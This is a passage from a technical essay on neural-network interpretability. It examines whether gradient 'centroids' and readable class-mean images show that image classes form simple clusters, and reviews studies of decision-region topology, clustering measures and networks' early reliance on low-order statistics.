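As with subtracting the average image m̄ from every class's weights, this changes no decision. The probabilities stay the same too. A network usually computes them with the softmax function, p_k = exp(F_k) / Σ exp(F_j), and the factor exp(v·x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. But each row of the Jacobian gains v, so with K classes the centroid becomes

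μ′(x) = μ(x) + Kv

The earlier two-pixel network had scores x₁ + x₂ and 1, and its centroid was (1, 1). Subtracting ½(x₁ + x₂) from both scores moves the centroid to (0, 0), but the network still assigns class A exactly when the pixels sum to more than 1. With ten classes, adding v · x to every score turns the centroid into a chosen picture if v is one tenth of the difference between that picture and the current centroid.

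Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observed more generally that adding any function g(x) to all the scores changes the gradient of each score without changing the probabilities or the training loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19 trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps based on the raw scores were strongly distorted, while those based on the probabilities were unchanged.

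For centroids, the most damaging choice of g is minus the average score. The new scores add up to zero at every input, so every output-level centroid is zero. Rewriting any classifier this way leaves its probabilities unchanged but removes all information from these centroids.

| Use of output-level centroids | Same linear function added to every score | Same non-linear function added to every score |
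|---|---|---|
| Picture or saliency map | Changes | Can change |
| Similarity between a centroid and its input | Changes | Can change |
| Differences between centroids, or a refitted linear probe | Unchanged | Can change |

The coloured Fashion-MNIST test falls in the last row because its centroids come from the class scores. Adding a function g that is steep only for red garments to every class score would allow the probe to recognise red, even though colour would not affect any decision. Using the difference between two class scores avoids this problem because g cancels, and the gradient of the difference shows which input changes move the network from one class towards the other.

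The tests on DINOv2 and DINOv3 use hidden parts of the network, where the softmax argument does not apply directly, but a similar problem can arise in other parts of a network. The language model GPT-2 subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates before each later block uses it, so adding the same amount to every output coordinate of a block has no effect on the rest of the model. The addition can still change the block's centroid, which is the gradient of the sum of those coordinates. Walker and colleagues nonetheless had some success with GPT-2-Large. They ranked the neurons in one layer by how much altering each one changed the centroid, and a neuron that earlier work had linked to predicting the word "an" ranked near the 99.8th percentile. The centroid can evidently be informative in a particular trained model, though this is not guaranteed.

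### What training does to the sum

Ordinary training does little to make the sum of the class scores meaningful. Most classifiers minimise the cross-entropy loss −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. The slope of this loss is p − 1 with respect to the correct class's score, and for each other score it is that class's probability, so the slopes add up to zero. If a final linear layer computes the scores from features h(x), with weights w_k for each class k, the updates to the w_k therefore also add up to zero over the classes.

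With plain gradient descent, the sum s = Σ w_k stays at its random starting value throughout training, so the centroid of the whole network, J_h(x)ᵀs, is the gradient of a random mixture of the learned features. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, pulls s towards zero. Optimisers that scale each weight's update separately, such as Adam, break the exact cancellation of updates that keeps s fixed.

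This may explain why local centroids show outlines in trained networks and nothing useful in untrained ones. If the features respond to edges, almost any mixture of them will too. Srinivas and Fleuret offer a related explanation for individual score gradients. They treat each score as an implicit estimate of how probable an image is within its class, and suggest that the gradients look structured when this estimate resembles the real distribution. Training a network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, to improve that match made the gradients more structured but lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%.

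### When a centroid looks like its input

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues study an extreme case, in which the centroid at an input x is a multiple of x. They call a network centroid-aligned if this holds at every training example. Centroid alignment follows from a stronger property, normal alignment, in which every row of the Jacobian at x is a multiple of x. They prove that among classifiers with a limit on the combined size of the Jacobian and the constant terms at each training example, the one with the lowest loss is normal-aligned. The theorem assumes sparse data, which roughly means that the model can fit each example without affecting the others. The intuition comes from radar, where a receiver detects a known signal best by comparing what it receives with a copy of that signal. Similarly, among all weight vectors of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as x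 gives x the highest score.

Real networks approach this state only partly. In one comparison in *GrokAlign* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, cosine similarities between training examples and rows of the Jacobian ranged from about −0.25 to 0.28 with ordinary training, and from about −0.51 to 0.48 with an added penalty on the size of the Jacobian. Even a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°.

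The same penalty shortened grokking, the long delay between a network fitting its training data and performing well on new data. On 1,024 MNIST digits, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues reduced the average time to reach their target from 2,070 passes through the data to 329. The penalty also makes the network less sensitive to small changes, so the experiment cannot show that alignment caused the improvement.

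Alignment weakened as the rotations, shifts and noise applied to the 2,000 MNIST training digits grew stronger. The centroid thus resembles the input most where the training data vary least around each example. This is a poor basis for calling the centroid a prototype, because a prototype should capture what different members of a class have in common.

The paper illustrates the difference with a network that has one hidden unit for each training image. Every image is scaled to length 1, and each unit uses its image as its weights. Each unit's threshold is set so that only its own image activates it. For example, if the most similar other image has a dot product of 0.9 with the unit's image, the threshold is 0.95. The centroid at each training image is then a scaled copy of that image, unless the unit's outgoing weights sum to zero. Yet the network is a lookup table that gives the same output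 for every input that activates no unit.

The centroid need not depend on the label. With squared-error loss, the optimal Jacobian at a training image x has βx in the row of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Relabeling a 3 as an 8 moves βx to a different row, but the centroid is the sum of the rows, so it is still βx. With cross-entropy and ten classes, the correct row is 3γx and each of the nine others is −γx/3, so the centroid is zero. The two solutions can differ only by a linear function added to all ten scores, in which case they make the same decisions near x, although one centroid is a sharp picture of the digit and the other is blank. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues do not consider the zero a problem, and they find alignment in residual networks when they compute centroids from intermediate layers, but those centroids are in latent space and are not pictures of digits.

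Averaging the centroids of all the training 3s would give one picture for the class. Under perfect alignment with squared error, and with images of equal length, that picture is just the class mean multiplied by β.

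## Whether readable centroids show that the classes form simple clusters

A row of ten legible average digits gives the impression that MNIST is an orderly dataset, with the 3s gathered in one part of input space and the 8s in another. The reasoning behind this impression has four steps:

1. The centroids are readable.
2. A centroid is readable only if the examples of its class gather closely around it.
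3. Each class is therefore a single cluster.
4. One simple region per class is therefore enough to classify the images.

Sapkota and Bhattarai found that their invex classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They suggest that this "might be due to the simple clustered nature of classes in input space" and cite a two-dimensional plot as confirmation. But readable centroids, a tidy plot and equal accuracy can all occur when the classes do not form clusters.

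### A visible difference between overlapping classes

Suppose two classes of 784-pixel images have the same average brightness at every pixel except 100, which are brighter by 0.02 in class B on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each pixel of each image has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 (ignoring the limits on pixel values). Each class has 6,000 images, as in Fashion-MNIST.

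Averaging 6,000 images reduces the noise at each pixel to 0.3/√6,000, or about 0.004. The noise in the difference between the two class means is 0.0055, so the signal of 0.02 is 3.7 times as large as the noise. Stretching the contrast makes the pattern easy to see. Coloring pixels white where the difference exceeds 0.01 and black elsewhere would get about 97% of them right, so if the 100 pixels formed a 3, the picture would show it.

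The class means are 0.02 × √100 = 0.2 apart. The nearest-centroid boundary lies halfway between them, 0.1 from each, which is a third of the noise's standard deviation. The rule therefore misclassifies about 37% of images. No other rule can do better, because these classes meet all the conditions under which the nearest mean is the best guess. In practice, one would have to compute the means from the 6,000 images, and the error would be about 40% because small chance differences at the other 684 pixels add up.

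The examples do not form useful clusters around their class means. A typical image lies 8.4 from the mean of its own class, which is 42 times the distance between the two means. The average distance between two images is 11.879 if they belong to the same class and 11.881 if they belong to different classes.

The picture is readable because there are many images. With 600 images per class, the noise in the difference would be 0.017 and the pattern would be hard to make out, while with 600,000 it would be crisp. The classes overlap just as much regardless of the number of images, so the best possible error stays at 37%. For a learned centre, the link between readability and clustering is even weaker, because the centre can move anywhere inside its region without changing a decision.

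### A plot made with the labels

Sapkota and Bhattarai made their plots by passing each image through an invertible network and then through a linear map that reduced it to two coordinates. A classifier that divides the plane into simply connected regions then predicted the class from these coordinates. They made plots for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not for MNIST. Two dimensions were too few for good accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

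Training used the labels to separate the classes in the plane. If it succeeds, the plot will show the classes apart, however they are arranged in the original pixel space. Sapkota and Bhattarai acknowledge part of this problem when they note that their plots cannot be compared with those from t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods that place similar images near each other, because those methods do not use labels.

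Labels can even make groups appear where none exist. Suppose 3,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 are each labelled by a coin toss. Finding a weighted sum of the pixels that equals +1 for every head and −1 for every tail means solving 3,000 equations with 3,072 unknown weights. This is possible unless some of the photographs are exact weighted sums of others. A second round of tosses gives a second weighted sum. Plotting the two sums against each other places all 3,000 photographs on four points, one for each combination of heads and tails, even though the labels are random.

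New photographs would not fall on those four points, so a plot of images held back from training is better evidence. But it mainly shows that the network can predict the labels, which was already clear from its accuracy. For example, Sapkota and Bhattarai's invertible network perfectly classified two interlocking spirals, while a linear classifier got only 72.0% of the points right and a network limited to a convex region got 82.5%. An invertible network can unwind the spirals, so a plot of its latent space could show two compact groups even though each class winds around the other in the original plane.

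A plot made without labels can reveal a mismatch between classes and clusters that training with labels would hide. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a six-class dataset that probably contains only about three clusters. Classes 0, 1 and 2 are mixed together, as are classes 3 and 4, while class 5 is fairly separate. The paper warns that analysts often assume class labels correspond to clusters, which is not always true.

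### One region per class on CIFAR-10

If simple regions were accurate only for clustered classes, they should do badly on CIFAR-10. Sapkota and Bhattarai trained their shared design three times with 100 available regions and three times with one region per class.

| Regions available | Accuracy in three runs | Average | Average with hard assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.59%, 83.62%, 84.45% | 83.89% | 83.59% |
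| 10 (one per class) | 83.75%, 83.95%, 83.86% | 83.85% | 83.75% |

The paper compares the best run of each version, 84.45% with several regions per class and 83.95% with one, and concludes that using several regions improves accuracy. The averages do not support this. They differ by 0.03 percentage points, and with hard assignments, the version with one region per class is slightly more accurate.

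One simply connected region per class is thus enough for about 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But 72% of the photographs are closer to the mean image of a wrong class than to that of their own class, so the classes are not clusters in pixel space. The centres Sapkota and Bhattarai displayed for CIFAR-10, from the best run with 100 regions, were also unreadable. An invertible network can bend a region into many shapes, as it did with the spirals, so high accuracy shows that the regions are flexible but is little evidence about whether the classes are compact.

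### Connected, convex and compact

Much of the research on the shape of decision regions concerns whether they are connected, which is easy to confuse with whether they are clustered. A class forms a compact cluster if its members lie close to their centre compared with the distance to other centres.

A class can be connected, and even convex, without being compact. Let class A fill a thin strip from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 100 along the line x₂ = 0, and class B another from x₁ = 60 to x₁ = 160 along the line x₂ = 1. The strips are convex and do not touch. The class means are (50, 0) and (110, 1), so the nearest-centroid rule puts its boundary near x₁ = 80 and misclassifies a fifth of each class.

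*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) tested whether decision regions are connected. Many researchers had believed that a network's region for a class consists of many separate pieces concentrated around the data. The paper uses an algorithm that looks for a path within the region between two images with the same predicted label, starting with the straight line between them. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm moves the midpoint back inside by the smallest possible change, then repeats the procedure on each half. It checks the finished path at closely spaced points.

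Fawzi and colleagues applied this to CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, using 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two photographs, a photograph and an adversarial example, and a photograph and a random noise image altered slightly so that the network gave it the same label as the photograph. The program found a path for every pair. On average, the paths were only about 0.01% longer than the straight line. Three other networks gave similar results.

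However, the regions were not convex. A random mixture of two images from the same region stayed inside it about 80% of the time. Mixtures of five or more images usually fell outside, according to the preprint of this work, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017).

If the region for pumas contains both photographs of pumas and images that look like static, and an almost straight path joins them, the region extends far beyond any group of puma photographs. We therefore can't tell from the region being in one piece how the photographs are arranged inside it, or whether they form a cluster.

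*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* restates a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues that gives conditions under which every decision region of a network is connected. No layer can be wider than the one before it, and each weight matrix must have full rank, meaning that it discards no more information than its shape requires. The activation function must be continuous, always increase, and take every real value. One example is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. The theorem makes no assumption about the data, so it also applies to a network that meets these conditions but was trained on randomly shuffled labels.

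Connected regions can also extend infinitely far if pixels may take any value. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, cites a result that every decision region is either empty or unbounded in ReLU networks with at least two inputs and no layer wider than the input.

### Loops that a region can fill

A connected region can still have a hole. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes by trying to stretch surfaces across loops. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop, using the path-finding method of Fawzi and colleagues. If a surface can span the loop without leaving the region, the loop can shrink to a point within the region.

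The surface starts as one four-cornered patch that blends the four images. The program classifies a grid of points on the patch. If any point has the wrong label, the program splits the patch into four and moves any wrongly labelled new corner back into the region. It keeps splitting each patch until all the grid points have the right label, or until the corners all have the right label and differ by no more than about half a grey level per pixel. A loop counts as filled only if every patch meets one of these conditions within 14 rounds.

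The main experiment covered six ImageNet networks, with 1,000 loops per network, one for each class. The program filled all 6,000 loops and never needed more than ten rounds. The share of loops filled without any splitting ranged from 6.5% for DenseNet-121 to 41.5% for Swin-T.

Swaminathan and Akgün also tested the program on an artificial region with a known hole, because a perfect score would mean little if the program filled every loop. The program correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was 0.5 grey levels or more, but it wrongly reported the loop as filled when the radius was 0.25 or less. The networks' regions could therefore contain small holes that the program missed.

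The second experiment compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100. An untrained network gave the same label to all 10,000 test images, so Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each class's average score to obtain several regions.

| CIFAR-100 networks | Loops tested | Loops filled | Typical share of the first patch with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2,000 | 2,000 | 82% |
| Untrained, with adjusted scores | 1,520 | 877 | 7% |

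The other 643 loops are unresolved because the program may have missed a surface that exists. The score adjustment also changes the regions, so Swaminathan and Akgün do not attribute the whole difference to training.

These results are consistent with the regions being simply connected, at least for loops through real images and at the tested resolution. The regions could still have cavities like the one inside a hollow ball, because finding a surface across a loop does not rule them out.

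The experiment gives even less information about clusters. The trained CIFAR-100 networks put nearly a third of test images in the wrong region (accuracy was about 68%), yet every tested loop was fillable. An untrained network that gave every possible input the same label would also have a convex and simply connected region, because its only region would be the whole of input space.

### Measuring clusters directly

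Whether the classes form clusters depends on the distances between labelled images, which one can measure without a network. Nearest-centroid accuracy is a good first test, but it cannot detect that a class forms two separate groups if both are far from the other classes. Other measures test more of the hypothesis.

The first compares the variance between classes with the variance within them:

B = Σ_k n_k ‖m_k − m̄‖² and W = Σ_k Σ ‖x − m_k‖², with the inner sum over the images x of class k

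Here n_k is the number of images in class k, and m̄ is again the mean of all the images. The share B/(B + W) is 1 if the images within each class are identical but the classes differ, and 0 if the class means are all equal. A common variant, the Calinski-Harabasz index, divides B/(K − 1) by W/(n − K), where K is the number of classes and n is the number of images.

The silhouette score works with individual images. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images of its class, and b its average distance to the images of the nearest other class. Its silhouette is

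s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for a dataset is the average of s over all images. It approaches 1 for tight groups that are far apart, is near 0 for overlapping ones, and is negative if images tend to be closer to another class than to their own.

Neither of these measures shows whether the classes could be found without the labels. One can test this by running k-means, which starts with k centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. One can then compute purity, the share of images that carry the most common label in their cluster.

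The two overlapping classes from earlier illustrate these measures in 784 dimensions. In the second column, the brightness difference at the 100 pixels is ten times larger.

| Measure | Difference of 0.02 | Difference of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the difference between the means | Readable | Readable |
| Nearest-centroid error, with exact means | 37% | 0.04% |
| Share of variance between classes | 0.014% | 1.4% |
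| Silhouette | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| Purity of k-means with two clusters | About 50% | Above 99% |

With the smaller difference, k-means does no better than chance. The variance of the images is 0.10 along the direction that separates the classes and 0.09 in every other direction. In a sample of 12,000 images, chance alone produces directions with a variance of about 0.14, so nothing leads k-means to split the images along the direction that separates the classes.

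In the second column, the classes are almost perfectly separable, but their silhouette is only 0.014 because noise at all 784 pixels contributes to every distance. On a two-dimensional plot, such a score would mean that the classes overlap almost completely. For raw pixels, a low silhouette is therefore weak evidence against clusters unless the nearest-centroid error is also high.

### Shuffled labels and ring-shaped classes

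Shuffling the image labels at random and recomputing the measure, preferably many times, shows what score would arise by chance. *A Distance-based Separability Measure for Internal Cluster Validation* (2021) illustrates this with a measure that compares the distribution of distances within classes to the distribution of distances between classes. When the labels are random, the two distributions are nearly identical and the score is close to zero.

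The shuffled-label control can rule out chance, but it cannot show that a difference is large. For the classes that differ by 0.02, the Calinski-Harabasz index would be about 2.7. With shuffled labels, it would average 1.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The real value would therefore be more than 30 standard deviations above the shuffled average, even though the best possible classifier would misclassify 37% of the images.

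The control is more informative when the plot or centres depend on training with labels. It then requires retraining the network on the shuffled labels. If the new plot of the training images shows equally neat groups, as it would in the coin-toss example, the neatness of the original plot is not evidence of clusters.

The choice of measure also depends on which shapes should count as clusters. *DCSI* (2023) compares existing measures with a new one based on whether each class, whatever its shape, is in one piece and separated from the others by a gap. The new measure is calculated by discarding images in sparse areas, then comparing the smallest distance between classes with the largest gap inside a class. All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

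| Two-class data | Silhouette | Calinski-Harabasz | DCSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian groups with means 4 apart | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| One circle inside another | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| One Gaussian group with random labels | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The Calinski-Harabasz index gives nested circles a score of zero, the same as random labels. *DCSI* treats this as a defect, and it is one for somebody who wants to find groups of any shape. But readable centroids are supposed to show that the classes form simple clusters, and zero is the right score for that claim because the two circles have the same centre and neither class gathers around it. A high DCSI score would not support the claim.

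### Published values for raw pixels

*Towards K-means-friendly Spaces* (2016) reports that k-means on the raw MNIST images had a normalised mutual information of 0.50, where 0 means the clusters carry no information about the labels and 1 means they match them exactly. The adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement over pairs of images and is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for perfect ones, was 0.37. *Deep Clustering Based on a Mixture of Autoencoders* (2018) reports the same two values and an accuracy of 53%, using the one-to-one matching of clusters to digits that gives the highest accuracy. Purity must be at least 53%, because it allows several clusters to share a digit.

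When class means are computed from labels, 82% of MNIST digits are closest to the mean of their own class. Without labels, k-means recovers little more than half of the grouping, even though it is usually told to look for ten clusters. This is easier than clustering without knowing the number of classes, which *Converge to Surprise* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) calls the strictest setting. The digits thus have some clustered structure in pixel space, but they do not form ten compact groups that k-means can find without labels. K-means probably groups some digits by slant or thickness, which can change more pixels than the difference between a 4 and a 9.

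Networks can find better groups without labels. *Selective Pseudo-label Clustering* (2021) reports an accuracy above 98% on MNIST. The network did not learn from the true labels, so those labels cannot have produced its groups, whereas they could have produced the groups in the plots by Sapkota and Bhattarai. However, the network's groups are in its latent space, so they do not show that the digits form clusters as raw pixels.

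On Fashion-MNIST, the same method reached only about 65%. In one run, the cluster matched to coats was more than three times its correct size, and most of the extra images were pullovers and shirts. These garments have similar outlines, so a method that groups images by appearance is unlikely to reproduce the retailer's categories.

Published k-means and silhouette values for the raw pixels of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are harder to find. On Fashion-MNIST, about a third of the images are closest to the mean of a wrong class, so at most some of the garment classes form simple clusters. For CIFAR-10, the nearest-centroid result is enough to reject the hypothesis that the classes form simple clusters.

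## Whether trained networks use the class means

The class means alone are enough to classify 82% of MNIST digits correctly. A network that gets 99% right may use the class means, or it may respond to the shapes of strokes and arrive at mostly the same labels. The ten mean images would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which method the network uses.

Batterman and Woodward's *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) is a philosophical analysis of why networks do well on new images. They distinguish the structure available in a dataset from the structure a network uses. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues treat a similar distinction as an open problem for interpretability research. They point out that saliency maps and some other methods can look plausible even for networks with random weights.

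### The first step of training

For logistic regression, algebra settles what the classifier uses at the start of training. With two classes, labelled y = 0 and y = 1, the probability of class 1 is

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights w is the average of (p − y)x over the training images. If w and b start at zero, p is ½ for every image, so p − y is ½ for class 0 and −½ for class 1. When the classes are equally large, each contributes half of the average:

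gradient = ½ · ½ m₀ − ½ · ½ m₁ = −¼(m₁ − m₀)

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient multiplied by the learning rate η, which gives

w = (η/4)(m₁ − m₀)

After one step, the weights are therefore exactly proportional to the difference between the class means. The constant b is still zero because the two classes' contributions cancel. If pixel values are measured from the average image, the boundary lies halfway between the means and the classifier is the nearest-centroid rule. With K equally large classes and a softmax output, the same calculation gives w_k = (η/K)(m_k − m̄).

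The second step already brings in something else. For small z, σ(z) is approximately ½ + z/4 − z³/48. Keeping only the first two terms, and again measuring pixels from the average image, each step adds

(η/4)(δ − Cw), where δ = m₁ − m₀

to the weights. Here C is the covariance matrix of all the images together. The term Cw is zero on the first step because w is zero.

In the earlier example, two pixels have a correlation of 0.9 and only pixel 1 differs between the class means. With η = 1, the weights are (0.5, 0) after the first step and (0.75, −0.11) after the second. Pixel 2 now counts against class 1, and the error has fallen from 15.9% to about 12.5%. The updates stop when Cw = δ, when the weights point in the LDA direction and the error is 1.1%.

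The z³ term adds averages of products of four pixel values. It grows with the cube of the weights, so it has little effect while they are small. It can change the direction in which the weights settle, unless the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix.

This derivation doesn't carry over directly to networks with hidden layers, which start from random weights and multiply several layers together. Experiments are needed to determine whether they follow the same order.

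### Training on copies of a dataset

The distributional simplicity bias is the conjecture that networks rely first on class means, then on class covariances, and only later on higher-order statistics. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) proposed it and tested it in two ways in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*.

The first test is a calculation for a single neuron trained with squared error. Two of its inputs place each example in one of two rectangles, one per class, and the rest are noise. The weights first turn towards the difference between the class means, and then towards the LDA direction. The next change comes from the fourth-order cumulant. A cumulant measures how several inputs vary together beyond what lower-order statistics predict, and for Gaussian data all cumulants above the second order are zero. The neuron's boundary is a straight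 line throughout, so the function stays equally simple while the statistics that determine its direction become more complicated.

To study deeper networks, Refinetti and colleagues made artificial copies of CIFAR-10 that preserve only some of its statistics. They trained a network on each copy, tested it on real photographs, and compared its accuracy with that of the same network trained on real photographs for the same number of steps. The table gives the results for ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers.

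| Training images | What they preserve | How long accuracy matched real training |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Mean and covariance | About 50 steps |
| One image-generating network per class | Mean, covariance and some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 steps |
| Images from a diffusion model | Higher-order statistics more accurately | About 2,000 steps |

Each step used 128 images, so the first 50 steps covered about an eighth of the 50,000 training photographs. Full training went through all of them 200 times. Samples from the Gaussians look nothing like animals or vehicles, but for those first 50 steps they were as useful for training as real photographs.

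A two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer showed the same order. So did a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, which makes it unlikely that small random starting weights are the cause. The results on CIFAR-100 were less clear. For the two smallest networks, training on the Gaussian copy at first gave the same accuracy as training on the real images, but for the deeper networks the accuracies separated very early. Refinetti and colleagues did not have the computing power to make more accurate copies of the 100 classes.

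The 50-step result concerns means and covariances together, so it doesn't show that ResNet18 used only the means for any length of time. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) separates their effects on an artificial task whose two classes differ in mean, covariance and higher-order cumulants. At first, only the difference in means affected the test error of a two-layer network. The covariances mattered later, and the higher-order cumulants last.

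In another experiment, Refinetti and colleagues merged the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, one with birds and the four vehicles and the other with the remaining five animals. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on copies of the dataset that had either one Gaussian per group or one per original class. Training on either copy matched training on the real images for the same number of steps, although the copy with one Gaussian per class gave better final results. Early in training, then, a single mean and covariance matrix adequately described a group that contained cats, frogs and horses.

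All of these comparisons use accuracy, which is only indirect evidence that two networks use the same information, because networks that each get 40% of the photographs right may get different ones right. The experiments also don't measure how much a finished network's performance depends on the means. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) gives a rough idea of how accurate a model can be using only low-order statistics. A model trained on a Gaussian approximation of CIFAR-10 classified 37.6% of the real test photographs correctly, compared with 27.7% for the nearest-centroid rule and over 99% for the best networks.

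### Moving one class's mean onto another

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the procedure. They trained networks on real images and tested them throughout training on edited or synthetic ones. This makes it possible to ask of one particular network, at one particular step, what it responds to. If a network relies only on statistics up to a certain order, it should meet two criteria:

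1. Giving images of one class the low-order statistics of another should make the network assign them to the other class.
2. Removing the higher-order statistics should not lower the network's accuracy.

For the means, the simplest edit of the first kind adds m_t − m_s to every image of a source class s. This gives the edited images the mean of the target class t and leaves the differences between them unchanged. However, it can make some pixels brighter than white or darker than black. The "bounded shift" of Belrose and colleagues avoids this while changing the values as little as possible. For example, if a pixel has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in three images and the target mean is 0.7, adding the same amount to each would push the last value above 1. The method instead sets that value to 1 and raises the others by 0.2, giving 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

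Coordinatewise quantile normalisation (CQN) works with percentiles. Let F_s be the function that gives the percentile of a brightness value at one pixel within the source class, and F_t the same function for the target class. The edited value is

x′ = F_t⁻¹(F_s(x))

The method adjusts every pixel and colour separately. If a pixel is brighter than the same pixel in 70% of dog photographs, the method changes it to a value brighter than that pixel in 70% of goldfish photographs. In an example from ImageNet, a Pekinese edited to match goldfish is still obviously a dog, but its fur has a reddish tint and the grass is a slightly darker green.

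A third edit, Gaussian optimal transport, transfers the covariance matrix as well:

x′ = M(x − m_s) + m_t

The matrix M converts the source covariance into the target covariance while moving the images as little as possible on average. For single-pixel images, M is the ratio of the two standard deviations.

Belrose and colleagues applied these edits to two convolutional architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and RegNet-Y, and to a vision transformer, Swin V2. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and CIFARNet, a new set of 200,000 larger photographs in ten classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. They trained most networks for 65,536 steps of 128 images each. Network size made very little difference.

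They scored edits by how often a network gave the edited images the target label. An edit that had no effect on an accurate network would score close to zero, because the network would still give the images their original labels. A score above the 10% expected by chance therefore means that the edit moved images towards the target class in particular, rather than just making the network's labels random.

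On CIFAR-10, all the networks tended to assign CQN-edited images to the target class between about step 16 and step 4,096, most strongly around step 512, which is less than 1% of the way through training. Transferring the covariances as well had a larger effect, and ConvNeXt gave the target label to more than 40% of the images after 1,024 steps. By the end of training, the networks were much less sensitive to low-order statistics, and accuracy often fell below 10%.

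The second criterion gave similar results. Belrose and colleagues removed higher-order statistics by generating images that match a class's low-order statistics but are otherwise as random as possible. In the simplest version, they drew each pixel independently from the values it takes in the class. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on these images than on images that also had the right covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training classified the independent-pixel images more accurately than real ones. This may be because independent deviations largely cancel out in a weighted sum of thousands of pixels, while deviations in a photograph cancel less because whole areas become brighter or darker together.

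### A picture that fits an early network

The mean image of a class is the same at training steps 0, 512 and 65,536, but the network's response to a change in the mean differs between them. Measuring that response requires editing an image to change the mean, while leaving most of the rest of the image in place, and checking whether the network's output changes. On CIFAR-10, the evidence suggests that class means describe a network better early in training than at the end.

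How far this holds depends on the dataset. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the networks lost little of their sensitivity to low-order statistics. Belrose and colleagues suggest this is because means and covariances are enough to generate very realistic images for these datasets. Their synthetic digits are clearly recognisable, unlike their synthetic CIFAR-10 photographs. A trained digit classifier may therefore still respond strongly to the mean and covariance, though these results do not show that it responds to the mean alone.

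SVHN is an exception, because no network ever did better than chance on its independent-pixel images, even early in training. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the variety of colours, fonts and backgrounds in the dataset, which makes the average brightness of a pixel a poor guide to the digit. The class means may therefore not describe even an early network well on SVHN.

### What the edits leave mixed together

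A successful mean transfer does not show that a network's weights look like the class means. In the two-pixel case, adding (2, 0) to an image of class 0 gives it the statistics of class 1, and LDA will usually assign it to that class, even though the LDA weights point along (1, −0.9) rather than along the difference between the means. In general, transferring the mean gives the source images the target's average score under a linear classifier with any weights. In the XOR arrangement, the class means are equal, so there is nothing to transfer, and we cannot learn from the edit how a network separates the classes.

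A failed transfer can also mean either that the network has stopped using a cue or that other cues outweigh it. For example, a network's preference for "dog" over "goldfish" might be the sum of a contribution from colour and one from shape. For a photograph of a dog, colour contributes 1, and the edit changes this to −1. Early in training, shape contributes only 0.5, so the total falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and the label changes. In the finished network, shape contributes 6, so the total falls from 7 to 5 and the label stays the same. Colour has the same effect in both networks, but shape outweighs it in the second. Measuring the change in the scores as well as the labels would distinguish the two explanations.

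The edits differ in what they change, too.

| Edit | What it transfers | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded shift | The mean of each pixel | The spread of values near black or white |
| CQN | The full range of values at each pixel, including the mean | Correlations between pixels, slightly |
| Gaussian optimal transport | Means and covariances | Higher-order statistics; pixels may leave the valid range |

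CQN therefore tests more than the mean. If a pixel is always mid-grey in one class and black or white equally often in the other, its mean is the same in both, but CQN would still change it drastically. The figures for steps 16 to 4,096 come from CQN, so some of the effect may be due to differences in spread.

Even a pure change of mean alters several things that a person would describe separately, such as overall brightness, colour, typical background and a faint outline when the mean dog is replaced by the mean goldfish. The change in label does not show which of these mattered. To test colour separately, one could transfer only the average colour, and then only the remaining pattern. As a control, one could add an equally large but unrelated pattern to the image.

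Another option is to edit the training images so that the network cannot learn from the class means. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) trained networks on data in which all classes had the same mean, and on data in which they also had the same covariance matrix. The second edit can add new information about the labels to the higher-order statistics. In some cases, networks learned to use this information after many passes through the data and eventually reached a lower loss than on the original images. The paper calls this "backfiring".

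An edit to the images could leave a trace that identifies their class. Brightness values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the edit stretches the values of one class by 10% and leaves those of another alone, the spacing between brightness levels will differ between the two classes. The network can then use this difference to identify the label, even if the classes have equal means and covariances.

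### Simple statistics or common patterns?

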